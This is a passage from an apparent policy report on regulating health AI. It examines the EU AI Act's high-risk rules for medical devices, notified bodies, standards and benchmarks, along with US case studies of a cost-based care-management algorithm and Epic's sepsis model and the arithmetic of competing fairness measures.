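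The weakness is that the company could define only an overall threshold, and then no threshold would apply to the 78% for rural patients. Article 10 helps a little, because it requires the data to take account of the geographical setting where people will use the system. A company that tested only in city hospitals would have trouble showing this. But it could include 2,000 rural people, measure 78%, record the result and satisfy Article 10's data rule, and it would still be unclear whether 78% was "appropriate".

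That standard can also rise, because compliance depends partly on the generally acknowledged state of the art. If competitors' models reached 95% sensitivity in rural clinics, an examiner could reasonably ask why this one should stay at 78%.

Developers must declare the accuracy level and the metrics in the instructions for use, and explain in the technical file why they chose those metrics. This should discourage the most misleading choices, because a company that reported only plain accuracy for the eye model would have to defend a statistic on which a useless program scores higher. However, the technical file goes to regulators and examiners, not to customers. If the company decided that group results were not "appropriate" for the instructions, an examiner could read that rural sensitivity is 78% while a hospital saw only the overall 90%, so hospitals should ask for the group results.

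Measuring fairness between ethnic groups is also difficult because EU law restricts the use of sensitive data such as ethnic origin. The Digital Omnibus added Article 4a, which lets developers of high-risk systems use such data to detect and correct bias if this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic data, would not do. They must protect the data and delete them afterward. The legislators extended this permission to deployers because deployers can cause bias too, as the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains. A hospital could therefore check the eye model's results by ethnic group under strict conditions, but Article 4a does not require it to.

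### How a medical device becomes high-risk

The EU regulates medical devices through the Medical Devices Regulation (MDR) and a parallel regulation for tests on samples such as blood. The AI Act builds on both. If a product covered by either regulation needs a third-party assessment before sale, the Act classes an AI system as high-risk when it is that product or a safety component of it.

That third party is a notified body, an organization that a national government has designated to check products. Device law uses the same classes as Australia's, from I to III, and most class I devices don't need a notified body. Software that provides information for diagnosis is normally in class IIa or higher, so the eye model needs a notified body and is therefore high-risk. The law firm Taylor Wessing expects the vast majority of AI-enabled devices to be high-risk too, with exceptions for some in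 class I.

Basing the AI Act's high-risk category on device classes avoids a second dispute about classification, but it ties the Act to decisions that legislators make for other reasons. If a later revision of device law moved some diagnostic software into class I to save companies money, that software could drop out of the high-risk category without any amendment to the AI Act.

The Digital Omnibus narrowed the meaning of "safety component". AI that only assists users or improves efficiency no longer counts, unless its failure would endanger health. A company and its regulator could disagree about, for example, an AI program in a retinal camera that reminds staff to clean the lens. The program assists users, but a dirty lens can blur photographs and hide disease. The change doesn't help the eye model, because the model is the device itself. According to the consultancy Donawa, the Commission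 issued draft guidelines on classification in May 2026, which may give companies some help with doubtful cases.

Both sets of rules apply to a high-risk device. Device law requires the company to show with clinical evidence that its product performs as intended and that the benefits outweigh the risks. The AI Act adds requirements on training data, bias, logs, human oversight and declared accuracy. The company can put everything into one technical file and one declaration of conformity. For the eye model, the clinical part of the file might report the 90% sensitivity, and the AI part would describe where the training photographs came from and how the company checked for groups for which the model performs poorly.

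### What a notified body checks

There is also only one conformity assessment, which Team-NB, an association of notified bodies, stressed after the Omnibus deal. The notified body examines how the company manages quality and reads the technical file. For AI it gains some strong powers:

- It can have full access to the training and test data where it needs this for its task.
- It can require the company to supply more evidence or run more tests.
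- If the company's tests don't satisfy it, it must carry out adequate tests itself, as appropriate.
- As a last resort, it can examine the trained model, including its parameters.

If the training data fall short of the Act's requirements, the company has to retrain the model before it applies again.

These powers let someone outside the company check the test result, which is the part of a measurable test that voluntary guidance lacks most. Their effect depends on how the notified body uses them. For example, a notified body that doubts the rural figure might test the model on photographs of 50 rural patients with the disease. If the model detects 39, the rate is again 78%, but the 95% interval runs from roughly 67% to 89%, which is too wide to show whether the model meets an 85% threshold. The notified body should then ask for several hundred more rural cases, but the Act sets no minimum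 sample size to support that request, and the body could instead accept the file as it stands.

The company chooses and pays its notified body. The Act requires notified bodies to be independent of the companies they assess and bars them from consulting work that would compromise that independence. They still have a commercial reason to avoid becoming known as the strictest in Europe, and the word "appropriate" leaves room for two of them to reach different decisions about the same model. A published threshold would protect both patients and strict notified bodies.

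A substantial modification requires a new assessment. For systems that keep learning after sale, changes that the developer described in advance and included in the first assessment don't count as substantial. The FDA's change control plans work similarly, and here too developers should test each new version against the original thresholds.

Hospitals must also follow the system's instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, and monitor it. If they have reason to think it endangers health, they must suspend it and tell the developer and the authorities. They must also ensure that the input data under their control suit the system, so they shouldn't feed the eye model photographs from a type of camera that the instructions exclude. But the Act does not require hospitals to re-examine a sample of the people the model clears.

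A company that breaks the high-risk rules can face a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For smaller companies, the maximum is the lower of the two.

### Benefits, health services and emergency triage

A system can also be high-risk because of its use. The Act's Annex III lists these uses, and several concern health and public policy:

- deciding, for a public authority, whether people are eligible for essential benefits and services, including healthcare, or whether to reduce or withdraw them;
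- assessing risks and setting prices for life and health insurance;
- ranking emergency calls, dispatching ambulances, and triaging patients in emergency care.

In Europe, a program like Medicare's WISeR would probably fall under the first of these, because its software helps decide whether public insurance pays for treatment.

A developer can argue that a listed system is not high-risk because it does not materially influence decisions, for example because it only performs a narrow procedural task such as sorting application forms by date. This resembles the American argument about whether an AI's output is a "principal basis" for a decision, but the Act limits it more tightly. A system that profiles people, meaning that it automatically evaluates personal traits such as health or finances, is always high-risk. For other systems, the developer must document its reasoning and register the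 system in an EU database. The Omnibus shortened the registration form but kept the duty to register, so a journalist or patient group should be able to see which companies have used this exception.

For most listed uses, the developer carries out the conformity assessment alone. It checks its own quality system, examines its own technical file and declares that the product complies. Outside examiners are scarce, and the Commission can extend their role later. A notified body assesses triage software that counts as a medical device in class IIa or above. But a program that ranks ambulance calls might not count as a device, and then its developer would assess it alone, even though a wrong ranking could also kill someone.

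Public bodies that use listed systems, and private companies that provide public services, have to assess the impact on fundamental rights before first use. So do users of AI for credit scoring and for life and health insurance. They must describe

- how they will use the system,
- how long and how often,
- which groups it is likely to affect,
- the specific risks to those groups,
- how people will oversee it, and
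- what they will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain.

The deployer sends the results to the regulator on a standard form. Public authorities also put a summary in the EU database. If a data protection assessment already covers some of this, the deployer can refer to it instead of repeating the work.

This exercise is useful, but it doesn't require measurement. Suppose a regional agency uses AI to decide who qualifies for home care. Of 6,000 applicants who do qualify, the software wrongly rejects 300, or 5%. It rejects 75 of the 500 who filled in the form in a second language, or 15%, compared with about 4% of the others. The agency could write that second-language applicants "may face a risk of wrongful refusal" and describe its appeals process. That would address the right group and risk without anyone at the agency calculating the 15%. The developer's technical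 file should contain accuracy figures for relevant groups, but it will cover second-language applicants only if the developer thought of them.

Deployers must also tell people when a listed system helps make a decision about them, and in many cases those people have the right to ask for an explanation of the AI's role. A rejected applicant can then at least find out that software was involved before deciding whether to appeal.

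The impact assessment does not apply to a system that is high-risk only because it is a medical device. A public hospital could therefore adopt the eye model without doing an assessment, unless it also used the model for a purpose on the list, such as deciding who is eligible for publicly funded treatment.

### The new timetable

The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026 for listed uses and in August 2027 for products. The Digital Omnibus postponed both dates.

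| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The Digital Omnibus takes effect |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for the Commission to specify which of the Act's duties it will limit where product law already gives equal protection |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules start for listed uses, such as benefits and triage |
| 28 January 2028 | Deadline for existing device notified bodies to apply for designation under the AI Act |
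| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules start for products such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply |

According to the official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, late technical standards and the slow appointment of national authorities caused the delay. The Commission had proposed to start the rules some months after it confirmed that the standards were ready, and no later than the two dates that are now law. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), by the law firm Cuatrecasas, reports that Parliament and the Council (which represents the national governments) both rejected this flexible start and insisted on fixed dates. Companies can plan more easily around fixed dates, but the rules can no longer start early even if the standards are ready sooner. As under the Commission's plan, the rules may also start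 before the standards are ready.

Notified bodies could be another bottleneck. Team-NB warned that those that assess medical devices might need a new designation under the AI Act. If many apply close to the January 2028 deadline, governments will have about six months to process the applications before the device rules start.

Products already on the market get a more generous exemption. If a company has lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before the rules start to apply, it can keep selling that type and model without meeting them, as long as the design does not change significantly. So the eye-screening company could sell its first copy in Europe in July 2028 and keep selling the same model for years without meeting Article 15, though device law would still apply. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception and must comply by August 2030.

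The exemption gives AI developers a bad incentive, although it makes sense for a scanner that a hospital bought years ago. Retraining the model on rural photographs to close the 15-point gap might count as a significant change and bring in the full set of rules, which the company could avoid by leaving the gap alone. The Commission could reduce this problem by stating clearly when retraining counts as a significant change.

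### Should device law handle medical AI on its own?

In health, the longest argument over the Omnibus was about where medical devices belong in the Act's Annex I, which lists product laws in two sections. The Act's high-risk rules apply directly to products in Section A, but hardly any of them apply to products in Section B, for which lawmakers have to write AI requirements into the product law instead.

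The Commission's Omnibus proposal of November 2025 left devices in Section A. But less than a month later, the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), a plan to simplify device law, would have moved them to Section B by changing the annex. The European Parliament backed the move on 26 March 2026, when it adopted the amendments in its *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The Council wanted to keep both sets of rules, and it prevailed in the deal of 7 May, which moved only machinery to Section B.

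The industry had lobbied hard for the move. In *AI Act deal lands* (2026), the manufacturers' association MedTech Europe argues that device law already sets strict requirements for safety and performance, and that a second layer adds paperwork without raising the standard and could delay patients' access to new technology. This is partly right, because a device company already manages risks, runs a quality system and monitors its product after sale, and it gains nothing from describing the same process twice. Delay can also harm patients, as in the Indian district with too few eye specialists. But the statement gives no estimate of how long the delay would be, and the combined file and assessment should remove much of the duplication.

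In the final text of the Omnibus, the legislators answer that the Act complements device law without duplicating it, because it covers risks specific to AI, such as bias, unpredictable behavior and poor robustness. For the eye model, this is the better argument. Device companies have to show that their products work for the intended patients, but the AI Act more explicitly requires them to examine their training data for bias and declare their accuracy metrics. These duties are the most likely to expose the rural gap. Under Section B, the eye model would still have been labeled "high-risk", but most of the duties that come with that label would not have applied, at least until they were written into device law.

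Team-NB thought the choice of section would make little difference to what developers had to do, because lawmakers would otherwise have transferred the Act's requirements into device law. Whether that is right depends on how firmly lawmakers committed to the transfer. According to the law firm Gleiss Lutz, the December 2025 proposal would require the Commission to take the Act's high-risk requirements "into account" when adopting further rules on devices. This is a weak commitment, because the Commission could consider a requirement and still leave it out. An expert interviewed by Medical Device Network favored bringing the AI rules into device law but expected a "disorderly transition" first.

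The Omnibus takes a safer approach with machinery by requiring the Commission to write the AI requirements into the machinery rules, where they must apply by 2 August 2028. If legislators ever move medical devices, they should attach the same condition.

The compromise for medical devices gives the Commission a new power to limit a duty under the AI Act where device law has a matching duty that gives equal or better protection, provided that overall protection does not fall. The duties on risk management and quality systems are the obvious candidates because device law covers both in detail, while the rules on data and bias are much less suitable. Until the Commission uses this power, companies have to follow both laws in full.

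In June, MedTech Europe (2026) welcomed the later start date but said it would keep pressing its case in the revision of device law. RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that Parliament's health committee has approved a version of that revision that largely keeps the Commission's proposal. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reports that the full Parliament was due to vote in December. The Council must also agree.

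Lawyers disagree about what this means for AI. Gleiss Lutz concluded in May that the move to Section B would not happen. Taylor Wessing expected the revision to become the main place for settling how the two laws fit together. The company should therefore prepare for both laws without treating the question as closed.

### Standards that could supply numbers

The Act leaves the technical detail to harmonised standards so that companies do not have to work out the meaning of "appropriate" by themselves. Following a standard is voluntary, but once the Commission has published its reference in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers, and a regulator who disagrees has to show why.

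The Commission asked the European standards organizations CEN and CENELEC for these standards in 2023 and wanted them by April 2025. The work covers risk management, data quality, bias, logs, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. The draft on quality management was the first to go out for public comment, in October 2025. Like the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, it sets out how a company should organize its work, but not how accurate its products must be. In July 2026, the legislators were still citing late standards as a reason to postpone the Act's rules.

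The standard on accuracy will matter most here, but it is unlikely to set a sensitivity figure for eye screening. It has to cover software that sorts job applications as well as software that reads scans, and no single figure would suit both. It could still do a lot of good by setting rules for how companies test and report accuracy. For example, it could require them to justify their choice of metric, report the uncertainty, test on data from new sites, and give separate results for groups that make up more than a certain share of users. The eye-screening company could then no longer meet the standard by reporting only an overall figure of 90%.

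More specific standards may follow. The Omnibus requires the Commission to request documents that help companies comply with both the AI Act and product law. A joint standard for AI that reads medical images could set minimum sample sizes, and perhaps minimum performance for common uses.

If standards are still delayed, the Commission can write "common specifications" itself, which give the same presumption of conformity. A company that doesn't follow them has to show that its own solution is at least equivalent, so they are harder to ignore than a standard.

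EU device law already uses common specifications to set figures for some medical tests. Under Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1107, a company selling an HIV antibody test for screening must try it on at least 400 HIV-1-positive samples, and the test must detect all of them. The test must also reach a specificity of at least 99.5% among at least 5,000 blood donors. An EU reference laboratory verifies the performance. These binding rules are a complete measurable test because they specify what to measure, which data to use, the pass mark and who independently checks the result.

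HIV is an easier case than eye disease because laboratories can establish with great certainty who is infected, while two eye specialists may disagree about a borderline photograph. The figures for eye screening would have to be lower and would need a rule for disputed cases, but the Commission could in principle set them. It could even do so without the AI Act, because the MDR also allows common specifications.

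### Turning the Act into benchmarks

Article 15 requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods for accuracy and robustness. In October 2024, researchers at ETH Zurich, the Bulgarian institute INSAIT and the company LatticeFlow AI released COMPL-AI, an early attempt at such a benchmark. It tests large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots.

The researchers worked in three steps:

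1. They took six of the seven ideas from the 2019 guidelines, leaving out accountability, and used the Act's text to derive 18 technical requirements from them.
2. They matched these with 27 benchmarks, mostly existing ones.
3. They ran the benchmarks on 12 models and converted the results into scores from 0 to 1.

To test robustness, for instance, they reworded questions and checked whether a model still answered correctly. To test fairness, they asked for recommendations on behalf of people who differed in a trait such as sex or race, and compared the answers.

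None of the 12 models did well on everything. Claude 3 Opus had the highest average, 0.89. The leading companies' models averaged 0.75 or more overall, but on avoiding discrimination GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.46 and Alibaba's Qwen1.5 72B Chat scored 0.37. As with the eye model, a good average hid a serious weakness. The researchers concluded that developers had focused on capability and neglected robustness, safety and fairness. All 12 models are now long out of date, but the method can be applied to newer ones.

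COMPL-AI showed that much of the Act's language can be turned into tests a computer can score. However, it found no adequate way to measure some requirements, such as explainability, and the available tests for privacy and copyright were too simple to separate good models from bad ones. A Commission spokesperson welcomed the project as a first step, but the benchmarks have no official status.

A low COMPL-AI score does not show that a company has broken the law. The benchmark has no legal pass mark, so nobody can say whether a score of 0.46 indicates a breach or just poor performance. It also tests general models, while Articles 9 to 15 apply to high-risk systems, which may combine such a model with filters, instructions and human checks. A hospital product might use a model with a mediocre fairness score for a task that the weakness does not affect.

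A high score is equally poor evidence that a model is safe for a particular task. A hospital that drafts discharge letters using the model with the best average score still needs a benchmark of real discharge cases in which doctors have marked the important facts in advance. For the eye model, notified bodies could test every company's software on a hidden set of photographs from European clinics, including rural ones. The Commission could start encouraging such a benchmark under Article 15 as soon as that article applies to medical devices, or sooner if it wants the results to be ready by then.

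## Two US hospital algorithms and the choice of metric

Most of the texts described so far let the developer or the hospital choose the statistic for judging a model. Two algorithms widely used in American health care did well on the measures their makers had chosen but badly on others that mattered more to patients. The main findings, from 2019 and 2021, concern software that has since changed, but a developer could easily repeat both mistakes today.

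### Predicting cost instead of illness

Many US health systems run care-management programs, which give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. This help is expensive, so health systems use software to identify the patients most likely to need it. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used commercial products. By industry estimates, such tools scored about 200 million Americans a year.

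The researchers studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The software scored each patient using insurance claims from the year before. It did not use race as an input. The hospital automatically identified patients whose scores were above the 97th percentile for the program and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

The hospital wanted to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but the developer had trained the software to predict how much each patient's care would cost. Its cost forecasts were about equally accurate for Black and white patients. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059. But the scores underestimated how ill Black patients were, because they cost about $1,800 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions.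 At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients 3.8. The researchers suggest that Black patients cost less because they had more trouble getting care, trusted the health system less or met with discrimination.

The researchers then trained three new models in the same way, changing only what each one predicted. They tested the models on a third of the data, which they had held back from training.

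| What the model predicted | Share of all costs in its top 3% of patients | Share of all active chronic conditions in its top 3% | Black patients in its top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Switching the prediction target from cost to illness nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the group that would get help. But a developer comparing the three models on general accuracy might have seen little reason to prefer one, because each was best at predicting its own target and none was bad at predicting the others.

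The study's best-known estimate is that removing the bias would raise the share of Black patients above the 97th percentile from 17.7% to 46.5%. It comes from a simulation that replaced healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The simulation used patients' actual conditions, which a real model has to predict, so the lower figure of 26.7% is a better guide to what a developer could have achieved.

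Human review did little to raise the share of Black patients in the program. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores. That difference could easily be due to chance.

Predicting cost was defensible because care-management programs exist partly to save money and insurers record costs reliably. A Society of Actuaries evaluation of ten leading algorithms also used cost as its measure of accuracy. The finding does not depend on the count of chronic conditions alone, which is also a crude measure because it gives mild and severe conditions the same weight. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anemia than white patients with the same score.

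The developer repeated the analysis on its own data from about 3.7 million patients and found the same problem. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Working with the researchers, the developer tried a target that combined health with cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

A hospital that checked whether the software used race as an input, as the US non-discrimination regulation requires, would have found that it did not. Even a rule requiring equal calibration for Black and white patients might not have exposed the bias, because the developer could have checked calibration against cost.

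### Epic's first sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and patients are more likely to survive if treatment starts early. In 2018 Epic, a company that makes medical-record software, released a model that scored each hospital patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's health system. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 (7%) of their 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019.

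Epic's fact sheet listed an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model, according to *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds* in Becker's Hospital Review. The AUC measures how well a model ranks patients by risk, and random ranking would score 0.5. At Michigan, the model's AUC was 0.63. With an alert threshold of 6, it flagged 6,971 stays, of which 843 involved sepsis, a positive predictive value of 12%. Its sensitivity was 33%, meaning it flagged about a third of the stays that involved sepsis.

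Doctors and nurses would have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. If they had reassessed patients at every high score to find sepsis beginning within four hours, they would have had to evaluate 109 patients to find one case, according to the trade magazine Healthcare Innovation.

Much of the gap between the two AUCs probably came from different definitions of sepsis. Karandeep Singh, one of the study's leaders, told Michigan Medicine Laboratories that Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated their onset to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model trained this way can score well by detecting what doctors already suspect. The Michigan researchers instead combined surveillance criteria with diagnostic codes backed by signs of inflammation and organ failure. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool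 less accurate than claimed*, Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the disagreement was about how to define sepsis and its timing. Both figures could therefore be correct, but a hospital that saw only Epic's would have expected a much more useful warning.

Epic replied that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to check many patients. According to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company believes hospitals need to tune the model first and set a higher threshold for ordinary doctors and nurses. Epic also pointed out that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom clinicians might otherwise have missed.

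The argument about the threshold is only half right. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms, but the model already missed 67% of cases and would then miss at least as many. The choice of threshold also can't explain the AUC, which is calculated across all thresholds. The 183 patients are a better argument, because they had sepsis and did not get antibiotics in time. But the model flagged about 38 stays for each of them, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how long each check takes and what else the staff could do with that time.

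Epic also cited a study of 11,500 patients at Prisma Health in South Carolina, which linked Epic's system to a 4% reduction in deaths among sepsis patients. A model with poor accuracy could still save lives if its alerts made staff more watchful, but the reduction could also reflect other improvements in care.

Later studies of the first version were mostly discouraging. A comparison of nine hospitals found that the model did worse at those where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common, according to University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that the model did no better than chance when researchers used only data from before patients received tests or treatment. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim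 and colleagues, 2024) reports a sensitivity of 14.7% in two county emergency departments, with a median warning time of zero minutes.

### The second version

Epic released a new version in 2022 that hospitals can train on their own patients' records. Andrew Wong, who led the Michigan study, also led a test of this version at four health systems, and it beat the original at every site (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*). More than 100 health care organizations were still using the original in August 2025.

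*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tested a locally trained copy at Mass General Brigham in the Boston area. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested the standard copy, without local training, at three other hospitals in the area.

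| Study of version 2 | Hospital visits | AUC per visit | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues (2026) | 227,091 | 0.82 to 0.92, depending on the site | 13% to 26%, at 60% sensitivity |
| Dutta and colleagues | 198,494 | 0.85 to 0.94, depending on the definition of sepsis | 11%, at 82% sensitivity |
| Tuttle and colleagues | 31,951 | 0.86 | 14.5%, at 62% sensitivity |

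The new version is clearly better, but these figures depend heavily on choices that a general requirement for "accuracy" would leave open, such as the threshold. To detect 60% of cases, one health system in the 2026 Wong study had to set the threshold at 14 and another at 37. A hospital that copied its threshold from elsewhere could miss far more cases than it expected, or get far more false alarms.

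The detection rate also depends on which patients are counted. Epic advises against relying on scores from the first hour unless a blood count is available. Wong and colleagues therefore excluded patients who developed sepsis within that hour and had no blood count. These patients made up 30% of the sepsis cases at Michigan. The model detected 60% of the remaining cases, or about 42% of all sepsis cases there.

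The AUC also depends on the definition of sepsis. Dutta and colleagues applied three standard definitions to the same visits. The definition used to train the model gave 5,832 sepsis cases and an AUC of 0.89, one for public health surveillance gave 3,881 cases and an AUC of 0.85, and one based on Medicare's quality rules gave 2,366 cases and an AUC of 0.94. A developer free to choose the definition could report 0.94 without changing the model.

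The results depend on the unit of analysis. Researchers usually take each patient's highest score and check whether it crossed the threshold. Tuttle and colleagues also checked the scores hour by hour to see whether sepsis followed within eight hours. The AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.62, and the number of false alerts for each true one rose from six to 24. The hourly figure is closer to what a nurse experiences during a shift, while the per-patient figure suits a hospital that uses the score once to put people on a watch list. The drop was smaller at other hospitals. Dutta and colleagues found an hourly AUC of 0.84 over the same eight-hour period, perhaps because their copy of the model was trained on local records.

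The new version depends less on doctors' suspicions. At Mass General Brigham, its AUC barely changed when the researchers used only scores from before the first order for blood cultures or antibiotics. But it fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they used only those from before the first lactate test, another early sign that a doctor is worried.

None of these three studies measured whether patients did better. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, an October 2026 commentary, contrasts Epic's model with TREWS, a sepsis system from Johns Hopkins that nurses and intensive care doctors helped design. A multi-site study found fewer sepsis deaths with TREWS. The commentary sensibly warns that the two systems differ in too many ways to attribute their different results to one cause.

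### How many hospitals check

Since performance varies so much between sites, a hospital should test a model on its own patients, and many do. ASTP (2025), the HHS office also known as ONC, reported that 71% of US hospitals used predictive AI in 2024. Of those, 82% had evaluated it for accuracy, 74% for bias and 79% after deployment, according to Healthcare Dive. However, these figures include hospitals that tested only some of their models, and ASTP found that fewer tested all or most of them.

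An earlier survey used a stricter question. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that 61% of hospitals using predictive AI models had tested them for accuracy on their own data, and 44% had tested them for bias. Hospitals may have improved since that survey in 2023, but some of the difference probably comes from the wording, because a hospital that reads a vendor's validation report might say that it has "evaluated" the model.

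Tests for bias are often missing from published studies too. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* (2026), a systematic review, describes a readmission model whose developers had not compared its performance across groups, although fewer than 2% of patients in its training data were Hispanic or Asian. It also describes KATE, an emergency triage system that was right for 78.5% of adults but only 67.1% of children.

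Even a hospital that does compare groups can reach opposite conclusions from the same results. Tuttle and colleagues broke their sepsis results down by age:

| | Under 34 | Over 69 |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Sensitivity | 35% | 67% |
| Share of patients without sepsis whom the model flagged | 1% | 32% |

The model performs better for young patients by AUC and false alarms but much worse by sensitivity, missing nearly two-thirds of their sepsis cases. Only 54 of the younger patients had sepsis, so the model's sensitivity for them could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 48%, but even 48% is far below 67%. Sensitivity is probably lower for young patients because they rarely get high scores, so a single threshold for all ages misses many who do fall ill.

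### Why fairness measures conflict

A better model would narrow some of these gaps, but part of the conflict comes from arithmetic. The false positive rate is the share of people without the disease whom the model flags. It depends on the prevalence p, the sensitivity s and the positive predictive value v.

Suppose a model screens N people, of whom p × N have the disease. It correctly flags s × p × N of them. Since a share v of all flagged people are ill, there are (1 − v)/v false alarms for each correct flag, or s × p × N × (1 − v)/v in total. Dividing by the (1 − p) × N people without the disease gives

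false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × s.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, used an equivalent formula to settle a dispute about COMPAS, a program that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend. ProPublica had found that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black people were nearly twice as likely as white people to have a high-risk label. The program's developer answered that a high-risk label was about equally reliable for both groups. Both claims were correct. With recorded reoffending rates of 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, a label that was equally reliable for both groups had to produce unequal error rates.

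The same thing happens in medicine whenever a disease is more common in one group. Each group below has 10,000 people. Group A has the same results as the invented eye-screening model, and the disease is twice as common in Group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with the disease | 1,000 (10%) | 2,000 (20%) |
| Correctly flagged | 900 | 1,800 |
| Falsely flagged | 1,350 | 2,700 |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 90% |
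| Positive predictive value | 40% | 40% |
| False positive rate | 15% (1,350 of 9,000) | about 34% (2,700 of 8,000) |

The model detects the same share of cases in both groups, and a flagged person is equally likely to have the condition in either group. Yet a healthy person is more than twice as likely to be flagged in Group B as in Group A.

If the model were good enough, the developer could lower Group B's false positive rate to 15% while keeping its sensitivity at 90%. The model would then produce 1,800 correct flags and 1,200 false ones, so the positive predictive value would be 60% in Group B and 40% in Group A. If the developer required equal false positive rates and equal predictive values, Group B's sensitivity would have to fall to 40%, and the model would miss 1,200 people with the disease instead of 200. Sensitivity, false positive rate and positive predictive value can each be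 the same in both groups only if prevalence is the same, the model never flags a healthy person, or it never flags a sick one.

The results of Tuttle and colleagues show this conflict. Sepsis occurred in 3.9% of white patients' hospital visits and 1.9% of Black patients'. Sensitivity was 63% for white patients and 60% for Black patients, and positive predictive value was 14% and 16%, respectively. But the false positive rate, the share of patients without sepsis whom the model flagged, was 15% for white patients and 6% for Black patients. The researchers describe performance as similar across racial groups, which is true of sensitivity and positive predictive value but not of the false positive rate.

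If a text specifies only "fairness", a developer can usually find a measure that its model passes and a critic can find one that it fails, without either lying or making a mistake. India's fairness standard allows the same disagreement.

### Letting the clinical use decide

One reply is that the conflict matters less in practice, because a model's purpose usually determines which measure to use. For example, Obermeyer and colleagues knew that the model could not satisfy every definition of fairness, so they asked whether patients with the same score were equally ill, since the score determined who got help. Chouldechova similarly argues that the effect of unequal error rates depends on how people use the score, and distinguishes scores that lead to a penalty from those that lead to a benefit.

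The reply works well for eye screening, where a health ministry should first compare sensitivity across groups, as in the Indian example, and could tolerate unequal false alarm rates. But when software recommends refusing insurance claims, a flag hurts the patient, so the insurer should first compare how often the software flags valid claims in each group.

Sepsis is harder because both errors can do serious harm. A missed case can be fatal, while false alarms lead to unnecessary antibiotics and lead staff to ignore the system. Doctors could reasonably disagree about how many false alarms in one group are acceptable to find one more case in another. Knowing the clinical use narrows the choice of measure, but someone still has to decide how much each error matters, and should do so before seeing the results. A regulator writing rules for one type of product can make that decision, and even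 a general text on AI can require whoever sets the pass mark to name the measure, the groups and the largest acceptable gap between them in advance.

The definition of illness also has to depend on the clinical use. In the care-management case, even a well-chosen fairness measure would have produced the wrong result if the developer had applied it to cost. The sepsis studies may have a milder form of this problem. The 2026 Wong study acknowledges that its definition of sepsis counts only patients for whom doctors eventually ordered cultures and antibiotics. Patients whose sepsis doctors overlook therefore count as not having it. If doctors overlook sepsis more often in one group, the model's sensitivity for that group could still look as good as for everyone else, because the calculation would leave out patients whom both the doctors and the model missed.

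## Where the five sets of requirements agree and differ

The main texts from the United States, WHO, India, Australia and the EU cover nearly the same subjects, and none contains a measurable test. The table below gives each text one of four marks on nine subjects. "Absent" means the text leaves the subject out, "principle only" means it states a value, and "process" means it calls for an action, whether or not that action is legally required. A "measurable test" would also specify what to measure, on what data, the pass mark and who checks the result. Each mark reflects the text's most specific provision on the subject, even if that provision covers only some systems.

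| Subject | US: HHS strategy and M-25-21 | WHO: 2021 and 2024 guidance | India: SAHI | Australia: *Guidance for AI Adoption* | EU: AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and performance | Process: test before deployment | Process: prove performance to a regulator | Process: compare with a reference standard | Process: test against criteria set beforehand | Process: test against thresholds set beforehand |
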